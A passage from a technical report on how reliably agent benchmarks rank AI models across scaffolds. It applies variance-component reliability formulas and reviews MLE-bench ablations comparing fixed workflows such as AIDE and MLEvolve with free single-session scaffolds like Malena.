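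The general effect of a scaffold cancels out when comparing models only if all the models run in the same scaffolds. If two competing companies each report results for their own model in their own scaffold, any difference between the scaffolds becomes part of the apparent difference between the models.

### A worked example

Take these invented variances: 1.0 for models, 0.5 for model by task, 0.6 for model by scaffold and 3.29 for the rest. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds,

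*R* = 1 / (1 + 0.5/50 + 0.6/2 + 3.29/100) = 1 / 1.343 = 0.74.

The scaffold term contributes 0.30 of the 0.343 in error, so adding tasks barely helps.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.89 |

Increasing the number of scaffolds from two to six takes 200 more runs per model and raises reliability by 0.15, while increasing the number of tasks from 50 to 500 takes 900 more runs and raises it by 0.02.

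As the number of tasks grows without limit, every term divided by *t* shrinks to zero, which leaves

*R* = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/*s* ].

With two scaffolds this is 1 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.77, so the experiment with 500 tasks had already reached the ceiling to two decimal places. Rearranging the expression gives the smallest number of scaffolds that could reach a target *R*:

*s* = [ V(model × scaffold) / V(model) ] × [ *R* / (1 − *R*) ].

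A target of 0.8 requires 2.4 scaffolds, so the experiment needs three. A target of 0.9 requires 5.4, so the experiment needs six, along with a large number of tasks.

A claim about two particular models requires a different calculation. Anand gives the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect as 1.96 × √(2 × error), where the error is everything in the denominator of *R* except V(model). With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, this is 1.62 log-odds. If one model solves half the tasks of average difficulty, the other would have to solve about 84% for the experiment to show that it is better in scaffolds of this kind. With six scaffolds, 72% would be enough.

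### The same runs, different claims

Whether a difference between scaffolds counts as error depends on the claim. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that a facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set that the researcher wants to generalize to. A facet is fixed if the experiment includes every condition of interest. A company that will only ever use two scaffolds can treat them as fixed, and if a model does unusually well in one of them, the company gets a real advantage.

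Comparing the possible claims requires three more invented variances: 2.0 for tasks, 0.8 for scaffolds and 1.0 for the task-by-scaffold interaction. The reliabilities below all come from the same experiment with 50 tasks and two scaffolds.

| Claim | Reliability |
|---|---|
| The systems (each model in each scaffold) rank in this order | 0.96 |
| The models rank in this order, averaged over these two scaffolds | 0.97 |
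| The models rank in this order in scaffolds of this kind | 0.74 |
| The models would get about these scores in scaffolds of this kind | 0.56 |

A claim that names its scaffolds therefore doesn't need any more of them. It needs more only when someone drops the names.

### Reliability on real benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs. Of these, 29,923 covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the rest came from the Harbor Index, a collection of small samples. On the nine benchmarks, their median reliability estimates ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking systems, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models.

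They also estimated how closely a model's scores in one scaffold track its scores in another on the same tasks. This agreement, which works like a correlation, ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. If the scores follow bell curves, two randomly chosen models keep their order after a change of scaffold about 55% of the time on the first benchmark and 82% on the second. The mean estimate for GAIA, 0.33, corresponds to 61%, close to the 58% that Gundlach and colleagues counted on the same leaderboard.

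Three of the benchmarks resemble parts of a research project. The table gives median reliabilities.

| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Hardy and colleagues list mean estimates of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.57 for agreement between scaffolds on these three benchmarks. They are the best of the nine for ranking models, apart from ScienceAgentBench, which is third by a modest margin. But every model on SciCode scored below 10%, so its ranking of models depends on a few solved problems. An unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

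The published reliabilities, 0.84 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.32 for GAIA, appear to describe a ranking from a single scaffold, even though each benchmark has two or three. Putting the paper's variance shares into the formula gives 0.83 for CORE-Bench Hard with one scaffold and 0.93 with three. For GAIA, it gives 0.34 with one and 0.51 with two.

This reading makes the low values less discouraging, because they describe what happens before anyone averages over scaffolds. It also allows a rough estimate of how many scaffolds a ranking would need for a reliability of 0.8:

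| Benchmark | Scaffolds needed |
|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 1 |
| SciCode | 1 or 2 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 3 or 4 |
| GAIA | 9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 14 to 24 |

The ranges come from two calculations, one using the mean variance shares and the other using the median reliabilities. The true uncertainty is wider. Still, the benchmarks differ enough that no single number of scaffolds works for all of them.

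### How far to trust the estimates

It is hard to estimate how much scaffolds vary with only two or three of them. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds is 0.63 to 0.95 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.004 to 0.58 on Online-Mind2Web. The intervals don't overlap, so agreement probably differs between the benchmarks, but neither estimate is precise.

Many models also ran in only one scaffold. ScienceAgentBench has 19 models and two scaffolds but only 25 pairings, so six models ran in both. Only two models did so on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and only one on USACO, a set of programming contest problems. With one model in both scaffolds, we can't tell whether a scaffold suits that model or helps models in general. Hardy and colleagues partly make up for such gaps by fitting all nine benchmarks together, but 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

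Even a nearly complete set of pairings can give an imprecise answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a similar analysis of its six models, with results for almost every combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The reliability was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. With only six models, the experiment could hardly establish how much models differ.

The theory also assumes that the scaffolds were drawn at random from some population, but they weren't. Hardy and colleagues describe them as "selected artifacts, often co-developed with the benchmarks they evaluate". Brennan accepts that the investigator decides which conditions belong to the population, and adds that other people may have little interest in the population she chose. Lewontin's objection to variance shares therefore applies to *R* as well.

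Anand's results show how much this choice can matter. When one model grades MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, extra questions cannot raise the test's reliability above 0.60 if the population of graders includes all nine that Anand tried, one of them deliberately weak, or above 0.80 if it includes only the six current ones. Including a badly matched scaffold could similarly limit the reliability of an agent benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B did very badly with ReAct in the Corral study, and whether to include a scaffold like that depends on what the claim should cover.

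Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the worked example included only close rivals, so that V(model) fell from 1.0 to 0.5, reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds would drop from 0.74 to 0.59 on the same benchmark. The comparisons people care about most tend to need the most scaffolds, because leading models often score close together.

### Spending a fixed budget

Someone with a fixed budget should write down the claim before dividing the money. If the claim is about a system, or about models in named scaffolds, the money is better spent on more tasks and repeat runs than on more scaffolds. If it is about models in scaffolds generally, the best division depends on the variances, which a small pilot can estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends such a pilot for language-model pipelines,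 covering the factors that will vary in use, followed by a decision study that compares designs of equal cost.

If every run costs the same and scaffolds are free to set up, the rule is simple. The V(rest) term depends only on the total number of runs, so the division between tasks and scaffolds affects only the two interaction terms. Their sum is smallest when

*s* / *t* = V(model × scaffold) / V(model × task).

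In the worked example the ratio is 1.2. With 100 runs per model, ten tasks in ten scaffolds would give a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for 50 tasks in two scaffolds.

Setting up another scaffold takes engineering time. Suppose each one uses as much of the budget as 25 runs per model, and the whole budget would cover 150 runs per model.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.74 |
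| 3 | 25 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.74 |

Adding a third scaffold is worthwhile here, but a fifth would leave too few tasks. The formula also doesn't account for the risk that a very small task set is unrepresentative, and five tasks are unlikely to represent a whole benchmark.

A study can also make room for more scaffolds by cutting repeat runs. MLE-bench recommends three runs per competition, which makes sense for scoring one system. With 75 competitions and the variances of the worked example, three runs in one scaffold would give a model ranking a reliability of at most 0.62. One run in each of three scaffolds would give 0.82 for the same number of attempts. But with only one run per combination of model, scaffold and task, a study can't separate luck from a real effect of that combination, so the pilot should include some repeats.

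For a claim about agent work in general, the benchmarks also become a facet. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The leaderboard's full set of runs cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100. But adding benchmarks doesn't remove the effect of a model generally performing better with one scaffold. The variances they estimate for the nine benchmarks together imply that the reliability of a single-scaffold ranking could not exceed about 0.82 with any number of benchmarks, while running a second scaffold on every benchmark would raise reliability from 0.75 to about 0.84.

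Sometimes adding scaffolds does little to make a claim about the model more reliable. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance, and even a design with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks had a projected reliability of only 0.51.

Reducing an interaction can also take less work than averaging over it. When Anand had the grading models choose between two answers instead of rating each from 0 to 5, the ceiling for a single grader rose to 0.99, though the graders then favoured whichever answer came first. For agents, the equivalent could be adding the kind of repair step that Corral left out, but the claim about the model would then apply only to scaffolds that have one.

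Testing one particular workflow reverses the roles of models and scaffolds. The test compares two fixed scaffolds, the workflow and a plain agent loop, so it doesn't need a sample of scaffolds. But a claim that the workflow helps models in general needs a sample of several models, and the error includes V(model × scaffold) divided by the number of models. A test with one model can show only what the workflow adds for that model.

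## Removing the fixed workflow in machine learning engineering

The most direct way to test a fixed workflow is to remove it one layer at a time, keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same, and measure how the score changes. On MLE-bench, the results have changed with newer models. In 2024, GPT-4o won far fewer medals in freer scaffolds than in AIDE. In 2026, several much stronger models did better in one long free-form session than in an AIDE-style tree search.

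### AIDE against freer scaffolds

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on all 75 competitions in three scaffolds. AIDE runs a fixed search, while OpenHands and MLAB are plain, general-purpose agent loops. The table gives percentages of competitions, with one standard error for the medal rate.

| GPT-4o in | Valid submission | Above the median human | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9 | 14.4 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
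| OpenHands | 52.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 ± 1.4 |
| MLAB | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

AIDE and OpenHands had almost the same share of valid submissions, but AIDE won about twice as many medals, so its advantage came from better predictions. About 16% of AIDE's valid submissions earned a medal, compared with 8% for OpenHands and 2% for MLAB.

It is less clear that the tree search explains AIDE's lead. Chan and colleagues found that the model often ended its run early in OpenHands and MLAB, sometimes within minutes, although it was prompted to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept calling the model until time ran out or the tree held 500 scripts. The comparison therefore changed both how the next step was chosen and when the run stopped. A loop that prompted the model to continue might have closed part of the gap without any search rule. With MLAB's tools, the model also kept opening files thousands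 of lines long, which filled its context window.

Jiang and colleagues, who developed AIDE, report a larger effect with a stronger model. On MLE-bench Lite, the benchmark's 22 low-complexity competitions, AIDE raised o1-preview's rate of valid submissions from 63.6% to 92.4% and its medal rate from 7.6% to 36.4%. Without AIDE, 12% of valid submissions won medals. At that rate, the extra valid submissions would have raised the medal rate only to 11%, so they explain little of the gain. The baseline is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues call it o1-preview "alone", but some simpler scaffold must have run the model, and they don't describe it alongside the result.

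So AIDE as a whole contributed a large part of the medal rate for 2024 models, but neither comparison shows how much of that came from its search and how much from its persistence.

### From chat to a coding environment

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) separated the model's contribution from the pipeline's using newer models. They rebuilt the common parts of machine learning engineering scaffolds in a single codebase so that they could change one part at a time. They used 30 MLE-bench competitions, mostly of medium complexity, and 29 of these for the layer-by-layer tests. Every run had one A100 GPU. Unless stated otherwise, the model is GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

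Besides the medal rate, they report a percentile, the share of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats. They also score each run in two ways. The final submission is the one with the best validation score, the only score available during the run. The best in hindsight is the one with the best score on the hidden test data. The difference between them measures how much a run loses by choosing the wrong candidate.

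The first comparison is between two ways of producing one submission in six hours.

- In **Chat**, the scaffold summarises the data, and the model must reply with a complete script. The scaffold runs it and sends back the error if it fails, until there is a valid submission. AIDE works in a similar way.
- In **Oneshot**, the model works in OpenCode, the coding scaffold, with a shell and files. It can look at the data, try things on a small scale and fix errors before it starts the one full training run that its prompt allows.

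Moving from Chat to Oneshot had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and another strong open model, Kimi K3, improved greatly, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 31B gained. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing, but the final versions, which had more training as coding agents, gained clearly. Brilliantov and colleagues show these results in a chart, without the paired intervals they give for later comparisons.

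This step removes a fixed routine of writing, running and repairing code, but it also gives the model new tools. A model with a shell can open twenty images and notice that half are rotated, which no summary of the data folder would reveal. We can't tell from the result how much of the gain comes from being free to choose the order of work and how much comes from the tools.

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that gains come from the model and its runtime, not from the scaffolding around them. This report counts the runtime as part of the scaffold, so citing the study as evidence that scaffolds don't matter would reverse the meaning of its largest effect.

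### Four search rules

Brilliantov and colleagues chained Oneshot sessions over 24 hours, using four different rules to connect one session to the next. Under three of these rules, each new session started from an earlier session's script and a written account of its design, and could refine or abandon that solution.

- **Chain** continues from the most recent script.
- **Greedy** continues from the script with the best validation score.
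- **UCB1** balances good scripts against ones it has rarely tried.
- **Best-of-N** starts every session from nothing.

UCB1 gives each script *n* in the tree *T* the value

*R*(*n*) = σ(*ŝ*(*n*)) / (|*V*(*T*)| − 1) + *c* √[ ln(|*V*(*T*)| + 1) / (|*C*(*n*)| + 1) ]

and develops the script with the highest *R*. Here |*V*(*T*)| is the number of scripts, and *ŝ*(*n*) is the best validation score reached by *n* or anything that grew out of it. The function σ turns that score into a rank, starting from 0 for the worst. |*C*(*n*)| is how many scripts have grown directly out of *n*, and *c* is 0.75. The first term rewards success and the second rewards neglect.

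Suppose the leaf project has seven scripts, with accuracies of 66%, 71%, 83%, 84%, 85%, 85.5% and 86%. The 86% script grew out of the 84% one, and the scripts at 83%, 85% and 85.5% are three failed attempts to improve the 86% script. Greedy would try to improve the 86% script a fourth time. UCB1 gives that script a score of 1 + 0.54 = 1.54 and gives the 85.5% script, which has had no improvement attempts, a score of 0.83 + 1.08 = 1.91, so it picks the 85.5% script.

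The choice of rule made little measurable difference. The largest gap was between UCB1 and Best-of-N, with UCB1 ahead by 2.7 percentile points (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6). UCB1 also led by 5.3 points in medal rate (interval −1.1 to 11.8).

The four rules differed more in how well they chose a final submission. In hindsight, the best script from Best-of-N's independent sessions was as good as UCB1's, but choosing by validation score lowered its result by 6.8 percentile points, compared with 4.0 for UCB1. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this happens because each independent session designs its own validation test. If one session holds out easy leaf photographs, a script that scores 88% there may be worse than one that scores 85% in another session, but a rule that picks the highest score would still choose it.

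They tried to fix this by having a first session build a validation split that all later sessions shared. Over 12 hours, the loss from selection fell from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the best script in hindsight dropped from the 68th percentile to the 63rd, so the final submission did not improve. The shared split made the scores easier to compare, but it apparently also narrowed what the sessions tried.

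### One session for the whole day

The last step removes the search rule and the division into sessions. In the resulting configuration, which Brilliantov and colleagues call **Malena**, the model has one session for all 24 hours and may build any number of solutions. It has three extra sets of tools, for registering submissions, checking the hardware and the remaining time, and running jobs in the background. Malena earned a medal in 59.4% of attempts, with an interval from 54.8% to 63.9%.

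| | Percentile, final submission | Percentile, best in hindsight | Malena's lead in medal rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | – |

Malena's best scripts were hardly better than those from UCB1 or Best-of-N. It performed better overall because it lost only 1.9 points in selection. The loss was presumably small because a model in one continuous session reuses the same validation code, which keeps its scores comparable. Carrying the validation split from one experiment to the next is part of integration, and here the model did it without a rule requiring it.

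The leads over Greedy and UCB1 are less certain than they appear in the table. Brilliantov and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling the runs of each competition, and at 24 hours they had only three or four runs to resample. With so few runs, this method understates the spread by roughly 13% to 18%. Correcting for this would widen an interval that starts at 0.4 enough to include zero. In percentile, the leads were not significant even without the correction. It is safer to say that removing the search rule did no detectable harm to GLM 5.2 than that it helped.

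### Decisions that stay with the scaffold

An audit of the seven decisions shows that most, but not all, moved to the model, although Brilliantov and colleagues describe this step as removing the orchestration altogether.

| Decision | Chat | Oneshot with a search rule | Malena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Code | Code between sessions, Model within one | Model |
| End of a stage | Code: first valid submission | Prompt: one full training run | Model |
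| What passes on | Code: error messages | Code: earlier script and write-up | Model, with automatic summaries when the context window fills |
| Surviving candidate | Code: best validation score | Code: best validation score | Code: best validation score |
| Going back | Code: retry after an error | Code: search rule. Model: repairs within a session | Model |
| Budget | Code: six hours | Code: six hours per session | Code: 24 hours. Model: how to divide them |
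| Stopping | Code | Code | Code |

The decision about when to stop matters most. Whenever the model ends its turn before the 24 hours are over, Malena's scaffold sends it a message giving the remaining time and telling it to continue. AIDE also kept the model working in 2024, while the freer scaffolds did not. The study has no version in which the session ends when the model considers itself finished, so it can't show whether GLM 5.2 would have worked the full 24 hours on its own. The message takes a few lines of code and contains no machine learning knowledge, but it could still have a large effect on the score.

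Some of Malena's small tools have a measured effect. Removing both the clock and the job tools lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, a loss of 8.9 points with an interval from 1.7 to 15.9. Removing only the job tools did no harm, so the loss probably comes from the clock. The estimated loss is larger than the difference between any two search rules. Brilliantov and colleagues infer that the model struggles to keep track of time without the tool. Chan and colleagues similarly observed that agents in 2024 rarely considered how long their code would take.

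Automatic reminders after 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the session lowered the medal rate to 48.9%. The model apparently did better when it could check the time itself than when the scaffold interrupted it with reminders.

### Delegation and parallel agents

Brilliantov and colleagues then added layers to Malena. They used 14 competitions, leaving out those that Gemma 4 31B could already solve and those that Kimi K3 could not.

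| Version of Malena | Medal rate (95% interval) | Plain Malena's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% (48.2 to 62.9) | – |
| Encouraged to delegate to other agents | 45.2% (38.1 to 54.8) | 10.5 (−1.0 to 22.0) |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% (42.8 to 61.9) | 3.3 (−8.2 to 14.9) |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% (23.8 to 40.5) | 22.4 (10.8 to 33.7) |

Letting three agents send each other messages lowered the medal rate by 22 points. The agents shared one machine and competed for its single graphics processor, so the test is fair for someone with only one machine but is weak evidence about three agents with a machine each. Judged in hindsight, the best script from three independent agents reached the 72nd percentile, compared with the 69th for one agent, but this advantage disappeared when the scaffold had to choose among their submissions.

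These results go against an argument in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that scaffold design increasingly limits what agents can do. The survey predicts that long tasks will depend more and more on software that coordinates several models. On MLE-bench, the coordination that Brilliantov and colleagues tried either didn't help or made results worse, though they tested only simple forms of it. The two works agree that the interface matters. The survey's early example is SWE-agent, whose designers improved results on software problems by changing how the same model interacted with the computer. The step from Chat to Oneshot is a change of that kind.

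### Four published scaffolds

Because simplified components might be weaker than the originals, Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published scaffolds, changing only some settings and fixing bugs. MLEvolve is the closest to AIDE. It keeps a tree of complete scripts, calls the model separately for each one, and uses preset operations to draft, improve, repair and combine them. AiScientist runs as a single conversation in which the model chooses the next tool and uses written logs as memory. In Arbor, a coordinating agent maintains a tree of ideas and passes experiments to other agents. ScienceFlow runs parallel workers and makes them switch to a new idea when progress stalls.

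All of them had the same 30 competitions, hardware, 24 hours and models. The table shows medal rates in per cent, with 95% intervals.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0 (55.6–64.4) | 62.5 (58.3–66.7) | 44.4 (37.8–51.1) | 17.8 (14.4–21.1) |
| Arbor | 60.0 (56.7–63.3) | 45.8 (41.7–50.0) | 50.0 (45.6–54.4) | – |
| AiScientist | 52.2 (46.7–57.8) | 47.1 (42.3–52.2) | 45.6 (40.0–51.1) | 20.0 (15.6–24.4) |
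| MLEvolve | 50.0 (46.7–54.4) | 39.2 (35.0–42.5) | 26.7 (21.1–32.2) | 22.2 (17.8–26.7) |
| ScienceFlow | – | 24.4 (18.9–30.0) | 34.4 (28.9–40.0) | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena beat every other scaffold by at least 15 points. Results with the other models were more mixed, and Arbor had the highest rate with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

MLEvolve is the relevant comparison for a claim about fixed workflows, because AiScientist already lets the model decide the order of the work. Malena beat MLEvolve by 10.0 points with Kimi K3, 23.3 with GLM 5.2 and 17.8 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and all three differences are significant. Part of each difference must come from the model's access to a shell in Malena, since the model in MLEvolve has no direct access to the machine.

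Part of the gap also comes from how MLEvolve chooses which script to submit. A language model reads the validation scores from the program's output, and MLEvolve submits the script with the best score. With Kimi K3, it produced a medal-winning submission in 63.3% of attempts, close to Malena's 65.6%, but submitted one in only 50.0%. With GLM 5.2, MLEvolve's best scripts were worse than Malena's, and a 15-point gap would have remained even if it had always submitted the best one.

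With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model in the table, the ranking reversed and MLEvolve scored higher than Malena. Its lead in medal rate was 4.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. On the percentile measure, which records smaller improvements, it led by a clearly significant 10.5 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 14.7. AiScientist, the other scaffold that leaves the order of the work to the model, did no better than Malena with Gemma. It reached the 33rd percentile, compared with the 32nd for Malena and the 43rd for MLEvolve. So the fixed workflow probably helped this model, and a fault specific to Malena doesn't explain the result.

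One possible reason is that Gemma has a smaller context window, about 256,000 tokens compared with a million for GLM 5.2, so it has to work from summaries more often during a day-long session. Brilliantov and colleagues tested this idea by limiting GLM 5.2's context to 64,000 tokens in ten of the harder competitions. The scaffold then had to summarise the history 9.5 times per run on average, discarding about three-quarters of it each time. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, with widely overlapping intervals. This result is compatible with a shorter context lowering the medal rate, but it is far from proof.

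Replacing Malena with MLEvolve raised Gemma's percentile by 10.5 points and lowered GLM 5.2's by 15.4, an interaction of −25.9 points, which is unusually clear for this field. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that workflows help weaker models and lose their value as models get better at working alone. Comparing Gemma with the three stronger models supports this, but the trend isn't smooth. Kimi K3 did about as well as GLM 5.2 in Malena and better in MLEvolve, and it lost less than half as many medal points from the fixed workflow.

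### Fairness to the other scaffolds

Malena's developers also ran the comparison, which raises the question of whether they set up the competing systems as carefully as their own. They report doing considerable work on those systems. MLEvolve and ScienceFlow at first failed with GLM 5.2 because of the format they used to request tool use, and the developers fixed both problems before the main runs. They also tried different time limits and stopping rules for Arbor and different numbers of workers for ScienceFlow, but none of these changes made a reliable difference.

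MLEvolve's results with DeepSeek V4 Flash depended heavily on reasoning effort. On a ten-competition subset, it completed an average of 18.5 scripts per run and won no medals at maximum effort. At medium effort, it completed 62.8 scripts and won medals in 25% of attempts. A tree search makes many separate calls, so long reasoning in each one uses up the day available for a run. Brilliantov and colleagues used medium effort for this model and describe the problem as specific to it. But they ran MLEvolve at maximum effort with every other model and don't report the same comparison for any of them. Some of its 23-point deficit with GLM 5.2 might disappear at a lower setting.

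Malena could have been tuned further. Its developers kept the job tools in the standard version even though its medal rate was slightly higher without them.

The systems competed with equal time and hardware but spent different amounts on the model. Malena sends its whole history back to the model at every turn, and with GLM 5.2 its estimated model cost was $12.12 per run, about six times AiScientist's $1.95. Including a day on an A100, which costs between $24 and $85, Malena's complete run costs only about 12% to 39% more. With Kimi K3, whose output is expensive, MLEvolve cost the most.

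### Scientific tasks in NatureBench

The winning methods for MLE-bench's competitions are public, so Brilliantov and colleagues also tested three of the scaffolds on 40 newer tasks from NatureBench. In each task, an agent tries to beat the published result of a recent paper from a Nature-family journal. Each run lasted eight hours. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a run beat the published result by the benchmark's required margin.

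| | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Malena | 21.7 (15.0–27.5) | 26.7 (20.0–32.5) |
| AiScientist | 17.5 (12.5–22.5) | 27.1 (20.0–35.0) |
| MLEvolve | 10.8 (7.5–15.0) | 11.7 (7.5–15.0) |

The two scaffolds in which the model decides the order of the work, Malena and AiScientist, did about equally well, and both did better than the tree search, MLEvolve. But NatureBench lets an agent request a candidate's true score as often as it likes and counts the best score from the run, which favours scaffolds that make more requests. The median run made 16 requests in Malena, 18 in AiScientist and 8 in MLEvolve. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that some of MLEvolve's deficit may therefore reflect fewer tries rather than worse ideas.

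Integration is also easier than in real research because the agent can look up the true score of every attempt. It doesn't have to design a reliable validation test or decide which candidate's results to trust.

### How the model ordered its own search

The scores show that strong models did not need MLEvolve's search rule. To see what the models did instead, Brilliantov and colleagues took snapshots of the code during runs on ten competitions and had GLM 5.2 label the techniques in each snapshot.

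In Malena, the models typically built one complete solution early and spent the rest of the day changing parts of it. In a competition on identifying individual whales from photographs of their tails, GLM 5.2 settled on a design within the first 17 of 80 snapshots. One program turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and another searched for the most similar known whale and decided whether the animal was new. All 63 later snapshots kept this design and replaced or adjusted its parts. The model once compared its score with the score it would have got by recognising every new whale, attributed the difference to the step that identifies new whales, and then chose to improve the photograph program first. In MLEvolve, the fixed workflow would have selected the script and the kind of operation.

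In Malena and AiScientist, the mix of techniques also changed during a run. Early work covered all parts of a solution, from data preparation to training. Work towards the end concentrated on combining several trained classifiers and on other ways to raise the score by a fraction of a point. MLEvolve's mix hardly changed after the first tenth of the run. Malena's and MLEvolve's models used the largest share of techniques that few other runs on the same task had tried, so Malena's models did more than apply standard recipes.

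A separate experiment suggests that the model also planned around its time limit. Brilliantov and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same instructions with different time limits, and its results after the same number of hours differed depending on the limit.

This is fairly good evidence that the models chose their next steps and divided their budget themselves, but weaker evidence that they did so effectively. GLM 5.2 labelled runs that included its own, and a rare technique may be rare because it is useless. In a published excerpt from a competition on tweets, the model changed its artificial training labels and lengthened training from three rounds to four in the same step, which AIDE's rule of one change at a time would have discouraged. Validation accuracy rose from 0.7199 to 0.7212, and the model registered the new version as its best. MLE-bench awards medals for predictions, not for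 knowing why they improved, so its scoring doesn't discourage making several changes at once.

### What the intervals leave open

Brilliantov and colleagues say that Malena matches or beats every other scaffold with the stronger models. "Matches" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which doesn't rule out a real difference. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Malena's medal rate was 5.6 points below Arbor's, with an interval from 13.3 points below to 2.2 above, so Arbor may well be better for that model. With Kimi K3, the two scaffolds had the same medal rate, but the interval includes a lead of up to 5.6 points for either one.

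AIDE's advantage over OpenHands in 2024 was 4.3 points. If a workflow helped a strong model by the same amount today, an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect it.

To support a claim of equality, researchers would need to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, say three points, before running the experiment, and then obtain an interval that lies entirely within three points of zero. No published comparison of search rules meets that standard, since even the narrowest medal-rate interval extends 5.7 points on either side. Brilliantov and colleagues attribute the lack of statistical power to the cost of 24-hour runs.

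The intervals also account only for chance variation in results on these 30 competitions, not for the choice of competitions. With Kimi K3, Malena did better than Arbor on five, worse on five and equally well on 20, so a different set of 30 might well have favored one of them.

The same caution applies to a result from software engineering. Brilliantov and colleagues cite a study by Sghaier and co-authors that examined 35 releases of coding scaffolds, holding the model fixed, and found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench. This is consistent with small returns from further work on scaffolds, but how small depends on how large an improvement the study's confidence intervals rule out.

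The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that three capable models did not need an AIDE-style tree search to reach a high medal rate on MLE-bench. They did significantly better in a free session with a shell, a clock and a reminder to continue.

### Replacing one free loop with another

The choice between two scaffolds can matter even when neither has a fixed workflow. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models on MLE-bench Lite, both in their own scaffold and in a general coding scaffold (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex). Their scaffold stores every experiment in a tree, as AIDE does, but the model decides which branch to continue and which candidate to submit. Runs lasted up to 12 hours.

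| Model | Du and colleagues' scaffold | General coding scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) | +4.5 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) | +7.6 |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) | −10.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) | −13.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) | +4.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) | 0 |
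| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) | −4.6 |

The first three models are the same size. Nex-N2.5-mini was the best of them in one scaffold and the worst in the other, so a buyer who saw only one column would choose differently depending on which column it was. Size alone evidently doesn't predict whether a model benefits from a given scaffold.

However, these differences come from only 22 competitions, so one medal in a single run is worth 4.5 points, and the figures for GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by about that much. The percentages for the three small models are consistent with three runs per competition. If all 66 runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 8.5 points, so even Nex-N2.5-mini's drop could be due to chance. The true error is probably smaller because both scaffolds faced the same competitions, but the main table gives no confidence intervals.

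Changing the model's training had a much larger effect. Du and colleagues produced MLExpert by training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B further, partly on records of stronger models working on machine learning tasks. This training raised the medal rate by 34.8 points to 72.7% in their own scaffold, where the model had practised, and by 27.3 points to 69.7% in Claude Code.

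## Testing fixed stages in systems that write papers and proofs

An agent on MLE-bench can compute a validation score for every script it tries, and strong models with such a score did well in a single session without fixed stages. An agent writing a paper or proof has no such score and must judge for itself whether an experiment supports a claim or a proof has a gap, so stages written by people might help more there.

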